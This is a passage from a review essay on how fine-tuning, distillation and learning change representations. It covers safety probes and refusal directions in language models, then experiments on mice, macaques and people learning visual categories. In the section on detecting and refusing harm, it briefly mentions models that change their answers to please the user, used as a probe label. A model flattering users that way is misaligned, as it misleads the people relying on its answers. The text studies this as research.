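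The measurements fit an added difference between the classes better than a turned one. Probes trained on the successors beat the base model's score in all eight cases, by 0.003 to 0.052. On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that the successors' own probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the angles. A new difference along a noisy direction, as in the third row, would produce this surplus, because it turns the line between the centres without helping a probe much. Tsatsos treats the surplus as exploratory because its margins of error are wide. Losses in AUC of about 0.045 for a single model also remain possible.

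Directions for other features also turned. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". Under distillation, most of them turned about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length turned further. In a less fully documented trial, models trained from the same base models by reinforcement learning alone barely changed, and the cosine between their activations and the base model's was at least 0.9998. So how far a representation moves depends heavily on the kind of further training.

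A probe can move from a base model to its successor without any fitting because the successor keeps the base model's coordinates. Separately trained models do not share coordinates, so Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, moved probes between six models from four families by first fitting a rotation that matched the models' activations on 600 unlabelled sentences. The probes then kept 94% to 99.5% of their advantage over guessing on several tasks that concern only the prompt. More flexible maps matched the activations on those sentences better, but the probes worked less well after transfer because the maps shrank some directions much more than others.

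### Detecting harm and refusing it

These results seem to conflict with what Du and colleagues found about the refusal direction. Both studies compute a direction by subtracting the average activation for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Du and colleagues found that the base model's direction hardly carries over to the fine-tuned model, while the other study found that fine-tuning turns the direction by at most 35 degrees.

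The disagreement may come partly from the procedures. Tsatsos compared the two models at the same layer and rescaled the coordinates so that a few large ones could not dominate. Du and colleagues searched all layers and word positions for the direction that worked best. If the search chose different layers for different models, a low cosine similarity between the directions would be expected.

The tests also differ in that a probe only has to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, which is a property of the text, whereas a refusal direction has to make the model refuse, which the base model rarely did to begin with. Alpman and Altun found the same difference when they transferred probes between unrelated models. When the label was whether a model changes its answer to please the user, the AUC of transferred probes fell from 0.82 to 0.62, partly because different models gave in on different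 prompts. Fine-tuning can therefore leave a class linearly separable while changing how the model responds to it.

### What the probes respond to

A probe that still works after fine-tuning may be relying on the wording of the prompts, which fine-tuning cannot change. Tsatsos tested this with classifiers that saw only the text. On XSTest, the best one, which counted short strings of letters, reached an AUC of 0.728, well below the 0.878 to 0.931 of the probes on the base models. XSTest uses the same alarming words in both classes, so the probes must have used more than keywords.

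On prompts from another collection, OR-Bench, the advantage shrank. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640, with the smallest gap, about 0.03, for Llama. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sound harmful on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled models, although the AUC hardly changed. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a shift in all of them can make a fixed threshold less accurate without changing the AUC.

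The threshold did not work across datasets either. When set to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. The probes therefore partly detect wording that sounds dangerous, and some of the class structure that seems to survive fine-tuning may only reflect wording, which any model trained on text would represent.

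## Evidence from animals and people

Neuroscientists can record the same brain area before and after training, though they can't save a copy of the earlier brain as developers can with a base model. If an animal learns from rewards, a change between the recordings could come from that feedback, from seeing the pictures hundreds of times, or both. Separating these effects requires another group of animals that sees the same pictures without feedback.

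### Mice with and without rewards

Zhong, Baptista and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised pretraining in biological neural networks*, included such a group. With their heads held still, mice ran on a ball through virtual corridors whose walls showed pieces of large photographs. Typically one corridor had a leaf texture and the other a texture of circles. A sound played at a random point in each corridor, and in one of them the mouse could then get water. After about two weeks, these task mice licked in anticipation only in the rewarded corridor. Other mice ran through the same corridors for similar periods without getting water, and a control group saw corridors lined with gratings (plain stripes).

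With a microscope that covers much of the visual cortex, the researchers recorded between 20,547 and 89,577 neurons at once. For each neuron they calculated a selectivity index,

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₂) / ((σ₁ + σ₂)/2),

where μ₁ and μ₂ are the neuron's average responses in the two corridors and σ₁ and σ₂ their standard deviations. They called a neuron selective if d′ was at least 0.3 in either direction. The analysis left out moments when the mouse stood still, which removed the pauses for drinking.

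The share of selective neurons rose clearly in the medial areas, towards the middle of the brain, in both the four task mice (p = 0.007) and the nine unrewarded mice (p = 0.0003). The three mice that saw gratings showed no such rise. In the primary visual cortex (V1), the share hardly changed in any group. Zhong and colleagues conclude that most of the change came from seeing the textures. With only four task mice, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate extra effect of reward.

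Reward did change activity in the anterior areas, towards the front of the visual cortex. Some neurons there became active in the rewarded corridor several seconds before the first lick and stopped firing when the water came. These neurons became more common with training in the task mice (p = 0.007) but not in the unrewarded ones (p = 0.71). When the mice later saw a second leaf texture that never brought water, the signal appeared there too at first, then faded as they learned not to lick. The researchers suggest that the brain may use this prediction of reward to learn from feedback.

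### Few selective neurons can be enough

A d′ of 0.3 is a weak preference. If a neuron's responses to the two corridors followed bell curves of equal width, a guess about the corridor from that neuron alone would be right 56% of the time. The summed responses of 100 such neurons with independent noise would have a d′ of 3, and a guess from them would be right 93% of the time. Real neurons share some noise, so the gain would be smaller. But in a recording of tens of thousands of neurons, a flat boundary may separate two corridors even if very few neurons count as selective, so a rise in the share of selective neurons does not show that the corridors became separable.

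In another analysis, closer to a linear probe, Zhong and colleagues averaged the activity of the neurons that most preferred leaves, subtracted the average for those that most preferred circles, and applied this fixed readout to new pieces of the same two photographs. It separated leaves from circles in every visual region, even in naive mice that had never seen the textures. The broad distinction was therefore readable before the experiment began, presumably because adult mice already have a lifetime of visual experience. However, the index they used compares averages over many trials, so it doesn't show how many single runs the readout would classify correctly.

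Exposure had a larger effect when the distinction was finer. In naive mice, the responses to two pieces of the leaf photograph were alike. After further training, many more neurons in the medial areas distinguished them, even in unrewarded mice, which had nothing to gain from telling them apart. The response to the second leaf texture also moved away from the axis that separates leaves from circles. Auto-association likewise spread the lines apart in the small networks of Harnad and colleagues.

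### Learning faster after exposure

If looking alone prepares the cortex, it should speed up later learning, as unlabelled pretraining does in networks. Zhong and colleagues tested this on 23 other mice. Eleven first spent ten days running through the textured corridors without reward, seven did the same in corridors with gratings, and five had no pretraining. All then trained for five days with a water reward in one corridor.

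The mice that had seen the textures told the corridors apart much sooner than those with no pretraining (p ≈ 0.005 on each of the first two days). By the fifth day all three groups did well. The evidence that the particular textures mattered is weaker, because the texture group did significantly better than the gratings group only on the second day (p = 0.035), and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The gratings mice also beat the mice with no pretraining on the first day, so some of the benefit came from getting used to the corridors.

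### Exposure that makes recognition worse

DiCarlo and Cox expected the brain to use the order in which images reach the eye to learn which changes preserve an object's identity. If so, a misleading order should teach it to treat different objects as the same one. Li and DiCarlo tested this in a macaque, in an experiment that *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* uses as its benchmark. An object appeared above or below the point where the monkey was looking, and the monkey moved its eyes to it. At one of these two places, the experimenters always swapped the object for another during the eye movement. Afterwards, neurons in the inferior temporal cortex (IT) that had preferred the original object preferred it less at that place, and some reversed their preference.

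Jia, Hong and DiCarlo (2021), in *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity*, looked for the same effect in people. Their 174 online participants were tested on telling faces apart at different sizes. Between tests, they watched pairs of pictures in quick succession, one at medium size and one twice as big. For some people both pictures showed the same face, and for others the face changed along with the size. Participants received no feedback about these pairs.

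Seeing the same face at both sizes improved recognition of the big faces, while seeing one face swapped for another between sizes made it worse. When one group saw normal pairs and then swapped pairs, its performance rose and then fell. Recognition hardly changed for faces not shown during the exposure, or for the exposed faces at a small size. The effect levelled off after about 800 pairs. Unlabelled experience can therefore push classes together as well as apart, depending on which images it links.

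Jia and colleagues then asked whether the changes in monkey neurons were large enough to explain the changes in people. They simulated a population of IT neurons in which, whenever one image follows another, each neuron's response to the earlier image moves 0.16% of the way towards its response to the later one, a rate taken from the monkey recordings. At that rate, if the later response stayed fixed, the gap between the two would halve after about 430 pairs. They also fitted a linear readout to match people's accuracy before exposure. With no further adjustment to the readout or the rate, the model predicted the direction, size and time course of most of the changes in people.

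A change in the representation, with a fixed readout, is thus enough to explain the behaviour. Other explanations remain possible because nobody recorded neurons in the participants, and the simulated neurons were based on those of monkeys.

### Monkeys that learn from feedback

Recordings from monkeys trained with rewards provide the most direct biological measurement of linear separability. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) trained three macaques to recognise eight objects, such as a dog, a car and a chair, on varied backgrounds. They then recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of these monkeys and three untrained ones while the animals passively viewed new images of the same objects, and fitted linear classifiers to the responses.

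With 159 recording sites, the classifier's d′ was 3.31 for the trained monkeys and 2.70 for the untrained ones, so training was associated with a 23% gain. The monkeys' own d′ rose far more, from 0.50 early in training to 2.82. The classifier could also match the trained monkeys' accuracy using untrained cortex, but it needed 142 sites, compared with 73 for trained cortex. Most of what the monkeys needed was therefore already linearly readable in IT, and Sörensen and colleagues infer that most of the learning happened in areas downstream of it.

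Linear readouts of an object's position and size were also better in the trained monkeys, by roughly 20% for position and 50% for size, although the task did not reward either. Full neural collapse would have discarded this information and kept only the object's identity.

The researchers also fine-tuned pretrained image networks on the monkeys' 800 training pictures, in 660 variations. Of these, 208 ended up about as accurate as the monkeys, and 59 of those also matched the difference between trained and untrained cortex on three measures, including linear readout. The share that matched was about the same whether or not pretraining used labels, and whether or not the output layer was trained first. The other 149 changed too much or too little on at least one measure, so accuracy on a task does not determine how much the representation has to change.

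Unlike the study by Zhong and colleagues, this comparison has no group that saw the objects without being trained. The untrained monkeys had not spent weeks looking at the eight objects, so some or all of the gain may come from exposure. A control with ten unfamiliar objects showed no significant gain, but it involved only one monkey from each group. Any effect of exposure would probably also be limited to the eight objects, since looking at gratings had no effect for leaves in the mice.

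### A later area changes more than an earlier one

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced neural plasticity in monkey TE compared to TEO during learning*, recorded from TEO and TE at the same time. Both areas are parts of IT, and TEO comes one step earlier in the visual pathway. Two monkeys learned to sort images that morphed between cats and dogs, one over nine days and the other over five.

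At first, a linear decoder was more accurate at identifying the category from responses in TEO than from those in TE. With training, accuracy rose steadily in TE and overtook that in TEO, which did not rise. The decoder also improved on cat-dog series it had not been fitted to. Over the same days, TE's responses to cats and dogs grew less alike, while responses within at least one category grew more alike. Networks show the same separation and compression. The changes occurred in TE, the later stage, just as fine-tuning changes the top layers of a language model most.

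The gain in TE came mainly from stronger responses to dogs, and part of the growing difference between the categories may reflect the expected reward. One monkey received more juice for dogs than for cats, to make up for a longer wait, and the other could earn a reward only on dog trials. The result also covers only two stages and two animals, so it is much less detailed than the layer-by-layer curves available for networks.

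None of these recordings shows which connections changed. A neuron's response can change because its own synapses did, because its inputs did, or because the animal pays attention differently. In artificial networks, researchers can compare the weights directly. In animals, the closest equivalent is to block a mechanism and see whether the effect survives. *How perceptual learning rewires brain connectivity*, a review, reports that repeated exposure to one pattern strengthens the response to it in mouse V1, and that blocking the NMDA receptor, which is involved in changing synapses, prevents this. That suggests that exposure can alter synapses without reward. But this result concerns the strength of responses in V1, where Zhong and colleagues saw little change in selectivity. Zhong and colleagues leave the synaptic basis of their own effect to future work.

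### People who learn to sort textures

Stevan Harnad's group ran the experiments on people that correspond most closely to the small simulations. The group's 2017 behavioural work found that learning to sort textures made members of different classes look more different. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* (Pérez-Gay Juárez, Sicotte and colleagues, 2019) added recordings of brain activity. Its black-and-white textures combined six binary features, small patterns scattered over the whole image. The two classes, called Kalamites and Lakamites, always differed in k of the six features, where k depended on the condition, and the other features varied at random. Participants sorted 400 textures by pressing K or L and learned immediately after each one whether they were right. Those who reached 80% correct and stayed there counted as learners.

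In the second of two experiments, 41 people also rated how different the two textures in each of 40 pairs were, on a scale from 1 to 9, before and after training. Pérez-Gay and colleagues later repeated the design with more than 90 people and the fish drawings. The table gives the average change in the ratings.

| Stimuli | Group | Pairs from different classes | Pairs from the same class |
|---|---|---|---|
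| Textures, k = 5 | Learners | +2.16 | −1.15 |
| Textures, k = 4 | Learners | +1.35 | +0.46 (not significant) |
| Textures, both | Non-learners | +0.78 (not significant) | +0.38 (not significant) |
| Fish, k = 1 to 4 | Learners | +1.52 | −1.17 |
| Fish, k = 1 to 4 | Non-learners | +0.45 | −0.02 (not significant) |

Learners showed separation in every condition, as the networks did, and usually showed compression too. People who had the same training but failed to learn changed much less. For the textures, the non-learners' ratings drifted upwards for both kinds of pair, which resembles the general spreading that auto-association causes.

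Some class structure also appeared before any feedback. Six or seven people in the easier texture condition scored above 80% from the start of training, having only rated the 40 pairs beforehand. Before training, the other learners already rated pairs from different classes as more different than pairs from the same class (5.04 against 4.01), while non-learners did not clearly do so (4.87 against 4.55). This agrees with the unlabelled stage of the simulations. But participants were not assigned to be learners, so it could also mean that people who happened to notice the right features went on to succeed.

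In Thériault and colleagues' simulations, the change was larger at low k, but people did not show this pattern. Among people who learned the textures, the change was larger in the easier condition, and k had no detectable effect with the fish stimuli. k also did not reliably determine difficulty. In the first texture experiment, learners needed about as many trials when three features identified the class (138) as when all six did (140). Real features are not equally visible, and each texture condition used only one combination of them. A fair test would need to vary the combinations and include many more people.

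### When the brain response changes

People could change their difference ratings just because they now know that two things have different names. To check, the researchers recorded the voltage at the scalp just after each image appeared. Early waves mostly reflect seeing and later ones deciding. In people who learned the texture classes, an early wave called the N1, at 150 to 220 milliseconds, became smaller, and a later one, after about half a second, became larger. The size of the N1 after learning correlated with how much the classes separated in the ratings (0.60), while the later wave was related to accuracy and speed. These results favour a change in seeing, although the N1 difference between learners and non-learners was not significant in the first experiment and was borderline in the second (p = 0.051).

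With the fish, the early change came in a different wave, the P1, at 80 to 140 milliseconds, and the drop in the N1 was not significant after correction for multiple tests. This time the late wave predicted the change in ratings better than the early one did. Pérez-Gay and colleagues think participants may have learned where to look, since a fin is always in the same place. That would change what reaches the visual system rather than how it represents the fish. They also doubt that 200 trials in a single session are enough for a lasting change in perception, and have begun experiments that spread the training over weeks.
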